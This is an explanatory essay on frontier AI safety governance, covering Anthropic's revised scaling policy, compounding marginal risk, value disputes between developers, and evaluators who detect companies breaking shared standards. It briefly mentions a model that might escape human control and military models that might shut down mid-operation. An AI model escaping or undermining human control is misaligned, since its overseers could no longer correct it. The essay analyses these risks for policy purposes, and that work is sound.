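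Anthropic rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.4, in force since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the entire industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

On its own, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones against people using its models to make known chemical and biological weapons. The protections include filters, controls on who may bypass them, and security against theft. Anthropic also promises to publish a risk report every three to six months and to set safety goals publicly, though it does not treat the goals as hard commitments.

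Anthropic recommends more for the industry than it plans to do itself. Some future models might replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded group would need to design a new biological weapon. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such a model make a strong argument that the model's use or theft would not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. This would probably require security at about level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, a level meant to withstand most attacks by leading state hackers. To address the same danger, Anthropic itself plans to extend its present level of protection to more uses and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats.

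In the policy, Anthropic does promise to delay some models, mostly those able to automate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make that argument, it will delay until its safeguards are as good as theirs. If it is racing a careless competitor, or one whose safeguards it cannot assess, it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

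The rewrite also changed what happens when Anthropic is unsure about its rivals. Under the old policy, it had to keep its safeguards unless another developer was being careless. Now its strictest promises apply only if it has good evidence that it is well ahead or that the others are careful. Companies rarely have good evidence about each other, so the change gives Anthropic more discretion.

| Framework | What the company will do alone | Effect of a less careful rival | What it asks of the industry |
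|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Hold back a dangerous model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | May lower safeguards, but must stay more protective than the rival | No separate list of recommendations |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Apply its own review before releasing a dangerous model | May lower security if similar public models have less | Adopt the recommended security levels together |
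| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Keep at least its present protections against known chemical and biological weapons, and report on risk | No firm promise to wait if the rival is close | Show by strong argument that catastrophic risk is low |

The OpenAI row may soon be out of date, because the company said in August 2026 that it would extend its framework to cover training as well as deployment. These clauses cannot cancel a legal duty. OpenAI and Anthropic handle legal requirements in separate documents, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, so the conditional promises mainly affect what the companies do beyond what the law requires.

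Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that the company would not have helped anyone by stopping model training. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told the magazine he feared that danger could now grow slowly without any single moment setting off an alarm. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, points out that some of the new industry recommendations were previously Anthropic's own commitments.

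Anthropic can fairly argue that a modest promise it will keep is more useful than an ambitious one it would drop under pressure, since other people plan around these promises. The risk reports are also an improvement. In them, Anthropic has to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models make its own contribution look small. But reporting a serious danger does not prevent Anthropic from releasing the model.

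### How small increases add up

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what models released by others already pose. Some comparison of this kind is sensible, because withholding a model that only repeats what is in every library would not reduce the danger.

A limit on the risk each release adds can still let total risk keep rising if every release changes the baseline for the next. Suppose a standard allows a release if it adds no more than 5 per cent to the existing risk. The first release raises the risk from 100 to 105, the second may add 5 per cent of 105, and so on. After ten releases the risk is 100 × 1.05^10, or about 163, even though every developer has obeyed the rule. Five companies that each release two models a year would reach that level in one year.

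Developers may also underestimate how much their releases add. In the last column of the table, each release adds 10 per cent, but its developer thinks it adds 5.

| Number of releases | Increase if each adds 5% | Increase if each really adds 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28% | 61% |
| 10 | 63% | 159% |
| 15 | 108% | 318% |

The Frontier Model Forum has itself warned that this use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep". Williams and colleagues compare it to the story of the frog that doesn't notice its water heating up. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

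The arithmetic assumes that each release adds some risk. Defenders of marginal risk can reply that a sixth model with the same abilities may add none, because a terrorist can already use the other five. Williams and colleagues answer that this is true only if the terrorist knows which model is the least protected, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing by combining it with another. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a model, and 60 of them have found an unprotected one and can run it. The other 40 know only a popular service that blocks them. If that service removes its filter because an unprotected model already exists, the number who can get help rises from 60 to 100.

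Accidents depend even more on how many people use a model. Suppose a careless company has 10 million users, and its chatbot gives seriously harmful medical advice to one in 100,000 of them, or 100 people. A careful company has 100 million users, and its chatbot does the same to one in a million of them, also 100 people. If the careful company adopted the careless one's standard, it would harm 1,000 people and raise the total from 200 to 1,100, and the other company's worse chatbot would not justify that increase.

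A second model that might escape human control could roughly double the chance of disaster, and several such models might make each other more dangerous. Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable test mainly for misuse, when people can already get the same capability just as easily from a model that nobody can withdraw. The European Union's code of practice appears to accept a narrow comparison of this kind for security.

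### Does a lone pause only help the careless?

Companies with conditional clauses have reasons for them beyond wanting an excuse. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to a summary of OpenAI's November proposal, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI similarly argues that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind.

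Whether a developer makes the world less safe by pausing alone depends on how close its rival is and how much more dangerous the rival's model would be. Suppose most of the danger comes from whichever company has the leading model, and the chance of a disaster is 2 per cent if a careful developer launches now with unfinished safeguards. If it finishes the safeguards first, the chance is 1 per cent if it stays ahead and 4 per cent if a careless rival overtakes it. Waiting is then safer as long as the rival has less than a one in three chance of overtaking. If the rival's model would be only slightly more dangerous than launching now, with a 2.5 per cent chance of a disaster, waiting is safer as long as the chance of being overtaken is below two in three.

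Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". OpenAI's experience last summer suggests that a developer can manage a short pause. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to deploy next and put its largest planned training run on hold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports "great cost and delays", including new monitoring that used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. Yet two weeks after publishing that account, OpenAI was describing the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra's release. A year-long pause would be much harder, and no leading developer has tried one.

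The argument also supports continued training better than it supports release. A developer can study a powerful model and use it in safety research without selling it to the public, as Anthropic did when it kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release. Companies reply that sales pay for the research, which is true, but limited access can also bring in some revenue.

A company that relies on the argument has to estimate how careful its rivals are, and it has an obvious interest in judging them careless. It may also be unable to find out, because companies keep some safeguards secret and their published test results may not be comparable. Williams and colleagues note that companies don't explain in their frameworks how they would overcome these problems. Under OpenAI's clause, the company's leaders make the final decision. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group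 of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must both approve a risk report in which marginal risk plays a major role. Their approval is a better check than the chief executive's signature, but both bodies are still part of the company's governance. Outside review is compulsory only in certain cases, and the reviewers may finish after the board has decided.

The evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit could do this job better. An evaluator with access to both companies could compare their safeguards and report that one company's were weaker, without revealing secrets. If no independent evaluator can confirm that a rival is less careful, a company should keep its own safeguards.

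Even accurate comparisons could justify any release if the baseline keeps moving. OpenAI measures whether a model is dangerous against the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons refers to the best AI models of 2023. A conditional clause can undo the benefit of those fixed dates by letting the company compare its safeguards with whatever a rival did last month. A standard could instead limit the total increase in risk since a fixed date, for example to 10 per cent. One release that raised risk by 5 per cent would stay within the limit, but a second would slightly exceed it because the increases compound. The first developers to release would use up the allowance, so the rule might start the race it was meant to prevent. Developers would have to agree in advance on how to divide the allowance.

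A simpler safeguard is a level of risk at which a developer must stop, whatever other developers do. But a careful company that reached that level would again have to pause alone while others continued. Anthropic would prefer third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate for all the relevant developers. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI now wants companies to agree on successive limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, with safeguards in place before each step up. The proposal doesn't yet specify the first limit or the evidence a developer would need to go beyond it.

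Until somebody settles those details, the courts may discourage companies from using their conditional clauses. A developer that installs a safeguard and later removes it because a rival has none can hardly claim it did not foresee the danger. Williams and colleagues compare such companies to five asbestos mines that employ the same worker in turn, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine could argue that its precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would hold all five liable. A safe harbour for developers who follow their published frameworks could remove that deterrent if the frameworks allow weaker safeguards.

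## What if developers disagree about values and not about danger?

The developers in the examples so far all wanted to prevent the same disasters but disagreed about how likely they were. Some disputes between developers are instead about values, and a trial with volunteers could not settle them. For example, in October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would write erotica for verified adults. Later that month Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, said that Microsoft would not offer such a service.

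Informed people can agree about the facts and still disagree on moral or political questions. If a shared standard imposed one company's morals on all the others, some members would leave, and they would be right to. But if companies may ignore a standard whenever their values differ, any company can avoid a safety rule it dislikes by calling its objection a matter of values.

### Would agreement on the facts end the dispute?

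One way to recognise a disagreement about values is to ask whether it would remain if both sides accepted the same facts. In the 1940s the philosopher Charles Stevenson similarly distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. He also noticed that attitudes often depend on beliefs, so better evidence may end a dispute that sounds moral.

Many disputes are about both values and danger. Suppose developer A wants to keep a model's weights private because it expects publishing them to cause 300 deaths a year, while developer B expects 3 and wants to publish. A mediator asks each what estimate would change its mind. A would publish if it expected fewer than 10 deaths a year, and B would hold back if it expected more than 100. They then pay for joint research and accept its estimate.

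| Estimate both accept (deaths a year) | A's decision | B's decision | Still in dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Publish | Publish | No |
| 30 | Hold back | Publish | Yes, over values |
| 300 | Hold back | Hold back | No |

At 30 they still disagree, because B thinks open research is worth more lives than A does, and further study of the death rate won't settle that. But both could sign a standard that forbids publication above 100, which would narrow their dispute to the range from 10 to 100.

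The method depends on honest answers. A company should publish its cut-off before anyone runs the tests, since afterwards it will be tempted to choose one that suits its plans. If it cannot name any finding that would change its mind, it is probably defending a value, even if it talks about risk.

### Sexual content for adults

OpenAI planned to launch erotica in December 2025 but was still postponing it in early 2026. Anthropic forbids its customers from generating sexually explicit material. In 2025, by contrast, Elon Musk's xAI gave its Grok model a flirtatious animated companion and a "spicy" mode for images and video.

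Part of this dispute is factual. Before launch, a company can measure how often its age check wrongly admits children. If 2 million children try to get past the check and it admits 5 per cent of them, 100,000 can use the erotic chatbot. Researchers can also study whether lonely adults become dependent on such chatbots. But even if the age check worked perfectly and nobody became dependent, some people would still find the product degrading, and others would still think that a software company should not decide what adults read. A safety standard can leave that judgment to each company.

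In late 2025 and early 2026, users of Musk's social network X used Grok to turn photographs of real women, and of some children, into sexualised pictures. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X. Hardly anyone who knew the facts defended the pictures, because the people in them had not consented. A developer's freedom to sell erotica to adults therefore does not extend to all sexual content.

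### Political and religious speech

A developer has to decide how its chatbot will respond when someone asks whether abortion is wrong or requests a cartoon of Muhammad. No single rule on political speech could suit developers in China, Turkey and the United States, because their governments make different demands. Since 2023 China has required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. That same month a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's output after the chatbot generated insults about President Erdoğan.

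Neutrality cannot settle disagreements about values, because people also disagree about which questions have two respectable sides. Most people think a chatbot is fair if it gives equal time to both sides of a tax debate, but it would seem to be taking a side if it did the same on whether women should vote.

Some facts matter even when developers disagree about values. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models argue about politics with nearly 77,000 British adults. The methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. Conservatives and socialists can both object to a chatbot that wins votes with false claims. A shared standard could require developers to measure how persuasive and accurate their models are, and let each developer decide how its chatbot discusses abortion.

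### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers by early 2026, but still barred them from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept it, and Anthropic refused on the 26th, according to the court opinion that Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Trump, who called Anthropic "radical left" and "woke", also banned federal agencies from using it, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*.

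Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so two courts heard the case, and they disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. As Popular AI (2026) summarizes the ruling's logic in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, a customer and a vendor can each refuse the other's terms, but the government may not use its other powers to punish a vendor for refusing.

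On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law is aimed at suppliers who might sabotage a product and that its history concerns hostile states, whereas Anthropic was a contractor openly enforcing its own terms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely.

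Anthropic gave a different kind of reason for each of its restrictions. Defense News reports that the company considered AI not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and opposed domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. Stated that way, the objection to weapons is about risk. If trials showed that an autonomous drone mistook civilians for soldiers less often than human pilots do, Anthropic's stated reason would no longer apply, although many people would still believe that a machine should never decide to kill. The objection to surveillance is about values, and making the system more accurate would not resolve it. Someone who believes in a right to be left alone would consider a system that tracked every American without error worse than one that made mistakes.

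The government's case also combined concerns about danger and values. Engineers can test whether Claude might stop working halfway through an operation, but testing can't settle whether a private company or an elected government should decide which lawful uses are acceptable.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the breakdown. Altman said it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and provided for human responsibility for the use of force. Two companies with apparently similar principles had reached opposite decisions about a contract. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). It had stopped using Claude by early October, somewhat later than planned (정, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, 2026).

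If every frontier developer had agreed to refuse the same two uses, the Pentagon would have had no comparable supplier. That would have pleased opponents of surveillance, but it would also have let a handful of executives set national policy, and they could use the same power to block something that most voters want. When a single company refuses, the government can still decide, and the company's staff don't have to do work they think is wrong. This is a good reason to keep military uses out of an industry safety standard and to let each developer refuse them without punishment. People under surveillance would still need a law to protect them.

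Military customers can also complicate ordinary safety rules. According to Constantin, a memo that Trump issued in June requires suppliers to get the government's approval before they switch off, weaken or alter a model the armed forces rely on. A developer that promised its rivals that it would withdraw any model with a serious fault might need the Pentagon's permission to do so.

### Publishing weights

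People who disagree about the danger of publishing model weights often also disagree about freedom. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The copy still fell short of the company's "High" threshold. An experiment like that can bring the two sides' estimates of the danger closer, at least until someone finds a better way to misuse the model.

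Supporters of publication also care about who controls the technology. Constantin notes that developers in India lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models overnight in June 2026, when the Commerce Department made the company cut off "any foreign national". Anyone running a downloaded model could have kept working. People's values differ on how much a country's independence is worth, in lives or in money, and on how much weight to give a researcher's freedom to take a model apart.

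If xAI sells erotica and Anthropic doesn't, each company has acted on its own values and customers can choose between them. But choosing a developer that withholds dangerous model weights doesn't protect customers if another developer publishes them.

Suppose five developers have similar models, and each would withhold its weights if publishing them were expected to cause more than a certain number of deaths a year. Their limits are 10, 20, 40, 70 and 100, and the best joint estimate is 80. If each decides alone, the fifth publishes, overriding the values of the other four. If any one of them can veto publication, the first developer's limit of 10 applies to everybody. A majority would support the middle limit, 40, over any alternative, because three developers would oppose raising it and three would oppose lowering it. This argues for a common limit on publication, even among companies that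 let one another set their own policies on erotica. It does not show that the five companies should choose the limit, since most of the people who might die do not work for any of them.

### General principles and the Dumfries House talks

The easiest way to handle a contested value is to leave it out of the shared standard. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's research body, works on testing and security without asking its members to agree on issues such as abortion. Companies can then cooperate on reducing the risk from pathogens while disagreeing about nearly everything else. Developers can also agree on a general principle and let each company decide how to apply it.

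The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026, are an agreement of that second type. King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises discussions on international affairs, then worked on the text with them in confidential talks. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the participants. The Foundation does not call the companies signatories, though news reports often do, and OpenAI's George Osborne said the company welcomed the principles.

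King Charles's AI summit produced ten principles. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists their headings, which include "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and "Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate". Others concern the environment, education, and fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens. Companies and governments are supposed to judge their own choices against these values, according to Constantin's *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

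Agreement at this level does rule some things out. Thesis9 reports that each principle comes with practical implications. One is that a patient, student or defendant should be able to appeal to a human being if AI played a part in a very serious decision about them. A company could not welcome the principles and then sell hospitals a system that refused patients treatment with no appeal. The principles also call for protecting children from manipulation, so an erotic chatbot that any child could open would be hard to defend.

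The headings are much less useful to people who already disagree. Hegseth could accept the heading on human accountability and argue that a commander who launches an autonomous weapon remains answerable for whatever it hits, while an opponent could accept it and argue that somebody must approve each strike. Both sides of the dispute over publishing weights could cite the heading "Power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable", because publication takes power from a few large companies and gives it to anonymous people whom nobody can hold to account.

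According to LaCasse, Hassabis used the occasion to argue that developers should not build AI as an "autonomous, or conscious entity". The Foundation acknowledges that the principles cannot resolve questions such as AI's ultimate form. Hassabis could therefore support the document without persuading the other participants of his view, which may be one reason so many companies could take part.

According to Thesis9, the value of the principles is that they give journalists and campaigners something to quote back at a company. That will work for flagrant cases. It would work better if each developer also had to publish how it interprets each heading, so that outsiders could compare the interpretations before a scandal.

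The list's more serious weakness is that it treats danger and values alike. It covers "potential existential risks", as quoted in ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), alongside fulfilling work and opportunities for the young, and all of it is equally voluntary. A company may reasonably decide for itself what counts as fulfilling work, but if it also decides for itself how careful to be, it could kill people who have never heard of it.

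### Reservations

Governments often support most of a treaty but cannot accept one part. They can then join with a reservation, a formal statement that excludes or changes the effect of that part for them. The rules for reservations are in Articles 19 to 23 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

Under Article 19, a country may make a reservation when it joins unless the treaty rules it out or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's "object and purpose". Article 20 allows other parties to object, and a country that stays silent for twelve months is normally treated as having accepted. The treaty still applies between the two countries after an objection, unless the objector clearly says otherwise. When a small group has negotiated a treaty that makes sense only if everyone applies all of it, every party must accept the reservation. Article 21 makes reservations mutual,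 so a country that exempts itself from a duty to others cannot demand that they perform it. Articles 22 and 23 let a country withdraw its reservation at any time and require reservations, objections and withdrawals to be in writing.

AI developers could borrow much of this. A company that wanted to sell erotica could join a standard that restricted it, enter a reservation to that clause alone, and remain bound by the clauses on pathogens and hacking. Everyone would know where the company differed. A reservation to the limit on workable pathogen plans would fail, because preventing such plans is the purpose of the standard. Twelve months is too long to wait for objections in an industry that launches models every few weeks, but thirty days might be enough.

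Shared standards would have to drop the rule on mutual effect. If Mistral reserved the right to publish weights above the agreed danger limit, it would be absurd to release its rivals from the limit as well, because the limit protects the public and not the rivals. The UN Human Rights Committee similarly observed in 1994 that mutual obligations between states have little place in human rights treaties, because those treaties protect individuals.

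Countries have also used reservations to join a treaty while avoiding most of its obligations. Saudi Arabia joined the UN convention on discrimination against women in 2000 but said it was not bound by any term that conflicted with Islamic law. Several European governments objected that such a broad reservation left its commitment unclear, but Saudi Arabia remained a party. An AI company could do the same by accepting a standard "subject to our mission". Developers should therefore allow reservations only to clauses that the standard lists as open to them, and someone other than the company should decide whether a reservation is valid.

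### The margin of appreciation

In 1971 a London publisher, Richard Handyside, prepared an English edition of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish reference book for schoolchildren with a frank section on sex. Police seized more than a thousand copies. A court convicted Handyside under the obscenity laws and fined him £50, and the authorities destroyed the seized copies. The book was on sale in Denmark and several other countries, and a prosecution in Scotland failed.

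In *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights rejected Handyside's complaint that Britain had violated his freedom of expression, by thirteen votes to one. The judges found no uniform European conception of morals, and thought that national authorities, who knew their own societies, were usually better placed to decide what protecting children's morals required. They called this latitude a margin of appreciation, but the Court kept the power to review each restriction and insisted that free expression covers ideas that "offend, shock or disturb".

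Three years later, in *Sunday Times v United Kingdom*, the Court gave Britain much less latitude. The government had stopped a newspaper from publishing an article about the drug thalidomide while families were suing the manufacturer, arguing that the article threatened the authority of the courts. The Court considered judicial authority a far more objective notion than morals, with substantial common ground across Europe, and found a violation by eleven votes to nine.

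An AI standard could work the same way, giving developers a wide margin on erotica and religious satire and almost none on pathogens. A developer that makes a reservation claims its exemption in advance, whereas one with a margin of appreciation remains bound by the principle, and a reviewer later judges whether its decision was reasonable. A margin of appreciation suits political speech because nobody can list every awkward question beforehand.

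But countries that appear before the European Court cannot dismiss its judges. A reviewer paid by the industry would have less authority. Critics of the margin of appreciation also complain that judges can use it to avoid difficult cases and leave minorities unprotected from the local majority. Some protections for individuals, such as the right not to appear in fake pornography, should not vary with local opinion.

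### Bans and labels

In 1930, the American film studios tried to settle contested values with a single set of morals, the Hollywood Production Code. Martin Quigley, a Catholic publisher, and Daniel Lord, a Jesuit priest, had drafted most of it. The code barred any film that would "lower the moral standards of those who see it", and it forbade love affairs between black and white characters, any hint of homosexuality and the ridicule of clergy.

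The studios often ignored the code until 1934, when they agreed not to release any film without a certificate from Joseph Breen's office. Violations carried a $25,000 fine. Because the studios owned many of the best cinemas, a film without a certificate had almost nowhere to play. Breen's influence extended to political films. He advised against an anti-Hitler film, *The Mad Dog of Europe*, and no studio made it.

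The code weakened after a Supreme Court decision in 1948 led the big studios to give up their cinemas. In 1953 United Artists released *The Moon Is Blue*, a mild comedy about seduction, without a certificate, and it made money. The industry replaced the code with age ratings in 1968. A few powerful men had disliked interracial romance, or feared that audiences and churches would, and the agreement between studios turned that dislike into a national rule. The rule was not based on agreed facts showing that such romance was dangerous.

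Video-game publishers chose labels instead. After Senate hearings in 1993 about violent games such as *Mortal Kombat*, the American industry set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board. A publisher fills in a questionnaire and sends footage of a game's most extreme scenes, and raters assign an age category with a short description, such as "blood and gore". Parents who dislike gore can avoid the game without stopping adults who enjoy gore from buying it. Shops mostly cooperate. In a Federal Trade Commission test reported in 2011, only 13 per cent of the teenagers sent to buy games rated for over-17s succeeded.

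A label can still become a ban if a few companies control distribution. The large console makers refuse games rated Adults Only, and most American chains would not stock them. After players discovered a hidden sex scene in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* in 2005, the board changed the game's rating to Adults Only, and major retailers stopped selling it until the publisher produced a version without the scene. An adults-only chatbot could face the same problem with Apple, whose app store excludes pornography.

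AI developers could label their products by stating what sexual content a model will produce, how it handles political questions and which military uses they permit. OpenAI already publishes a Model Spec, a long description of how its models should behave. A model is harder to rate than a game because its answers vary and the company may update it after it has been rated. Raters could put the same thousand questions to every model after each major update and publish the results. Buyers could then compare models, though the tests would miss some rare behavior.

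Labels, like the film ratings that David Sacks favours, protect only people who can turn the product down. They therefore suit a model that writes erotica, but not one that helps someone make a pathogen, because the people who could be infected have no say in whether the model is used.

### When "values" is an excuse

Suppose the developer whose model produced nine workable plans refuses to add a filter and says it believes in free inquiry. It may be sincere, but its rivals can still ask who would be harmed, whether those people agreed to the risk, and whether the developer could undo the harm.

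| Release | Who bears the harm | Did they agree? | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erotic stories for verified adults | The user | Yes | Mostly, by withdrawing the feature |
| Sexual pictures of a real person | The person in the pictures | No | No, once others have copies |
| Chatbot with an open political slant | Users, and everyone if it sways an election | Users only | Partly |
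| Tool for mass surveillance | The people it watches | No | Only for the future |
| Weights that help make a pathogen | Anyone | No | No |

The shared limit should apply even to a developer that believes in free inquiry, because the harm would fall on strangers who never agreed to it, and nobody can recall a pathogen. The developer should decide whether to allow erotic stories for adults, because any harm would fall on people who agreed to it and could be undone. The cases between these two need more judgement. A label is probably enough for an openly partisan chatbot with few users. If the chatbot served half the electorate, a label would not help the other half, who would also live under whatever government its users elected.

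The three questions are not entirely neutral, because they draw heavily on John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrain people only to prevent harm to others. A century later, the English judge Patrick Devlin replied that a shared morality holds a society together, so private vice can injure everyone. On his view, erotica harms people who never consented to it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered that Devlin had no evidence that societies fall apart when their morals change. Devlin's claim is at least partly factual, so a developer that wants a common ban on erotica for his reasons should have to provide evidence for it, just as a developer that wants to launch has to provide its test results.

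Consent can also weaken over time. An adult who signs up for an erotic companion agrees to the first conversation, but that agreement means less after six months of dependence. A developer that knows many of its users have become dependent can no longer say that those users alone chose the risk.

Companies can abuse the word "safety" in the same way. Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering American lives with ideological posturing. Anthropic denied it, but any developer should be able to answer such an accusation. A developer that calls a use unsafe should name the failure it fears and the test result that would satisfy it. Anthropic could publish the error rate at which it would lift its ban on autonomous weapons. No such number exists for surveillance, so the company would do better to say openly that it objects on principle.

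## What can other developers do to one that breaks ranks?

A developer that objects to a rule on principle does so openly, but another might agree to the limit of four workable pathogen plans, find that its model produces nine, and release it anyway without telling anyone. Its rivals cannot fine it or take its model off the market. To enforce the agreement, they have to discover the breach, confirm that it was one, and make the developer lose more than it gained.

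### How much temptation an agreement can withstand

In the race game described earlier, two developers faced a single launch and both released too early. Companies that launch several models a year can punish each other next time. Economists summarise the effect in one condition. A purely self-interested developer will keep to an agreement as long as

G ≤ p·δ·L / (1 − δ)

Here G is what the developer would gain, once, by breaking the rule, p is the chance that others find out, and L is what the developer would then lose in every later period because they no longer cooperate with it. The weight the developer gives to the next period compared with this one is δ (delta), which is between 0 and 1. A loss of L next period counts as δL today, the same loss one period later counts as δ²L, and so on, for a total of δL/(1 − δ). Multiplying this total by p accounts for the chance that the developer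 isn't caught.

The table shows the largest gain a developer would turn down if L is 1.

| Weight on the next period (δ) | 25% chance of detection | 50% chance | Certain detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

A developer's δ is low if its leaders are impatient or doubt that there will be a next period worth caring about. If they see a 10 per cent chance each quarter that some company wins the race for good, δ cannot be higher than 0.9. At that value, with even odds of detection, they would turn down any gain up to 4.5 times the quarterly loss. If they put the chance of a win at 50 per cent, they would cheat for anything above half the quarterly loss. Amodei's case for common standards rests partly on how fast AI is advancing, but faster progress also makes an agreement less reliable, because developers expect the race to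 be decided sooner.

In the textbook version, everyone punishes a cheat by ceasing to cooperate. Here that would mean the other developers also stopped testing for biological risk, which would endanger the public far more than it hurt the cheat. It would hurt the other developers too, so they would probably soon resume testing. If they resumed after three periods, with δ = 0.9 and a 50% chance of detection, the largest gain from cheating that a developer would turn down would fall from 4.5 to about 1.2. The other developers therefore need penalties that hurt only the cheat and that they would be willing to impose.

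### Finding out

Once a model is on sale, rivals can test it themselves. They could repeat the trial with forty volunteers, although that takes weeks. But they cannot examine a model that a company uses only internally, or check whether the company ran its own tests honestly, without someone inside the company.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit evaluator, access much like its own employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In November OpenAI brought in four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and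 publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

A delay can make a report useless to rivals. If the company has already published a model's weights, rivals learn from a report three months later only that it cheated. If evaluators notice 80 per cent of breaches but only half of their reports come out in time to matter, the chance of detection in the formula is 40 per cent. The companies could solve much of this problem by letting an evaluator say immediately whether a model met the shared standard, which would reveal no trade secrets, and leaving the details until later.

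The evaluators also have less power than the bank examiners they are compared to. Bank examiners work for government agencies that can give a bank binding orders, and the bank cannot send them away. Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators and could presumably end the arrangement, although a company that suddenly did so would attract suspicion.

Government testers also rely on developers to invite them. In the United States, a Commerce Department centre now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) does the testing. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic first agreed to give the government early access for testing. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The centre might find nine workable plans where the company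 reported three, but it has no known duty to tell the company's rivals.

李 reports that some of the people planning the industry's standards body doubt the centre has enough resources for frontier models. The centre's independence is also in question. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) describes a request for officials there to report informally to a White House office. After the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, many people would distrust a government finding against that company even if the finding was correct.

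In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute says it does not want to mandate requirements and offers to help develop good practice. It also warns that risks now emerge while developers are still building a model. A test just before release would come too late to catch a breach at that stage.

Developers also tell each other about problems. The March 2025 agreement among Frontier Model Forum members covers vulnerabilities, threats, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) reports that sharing in the first year led to concrete improvements in members' security.

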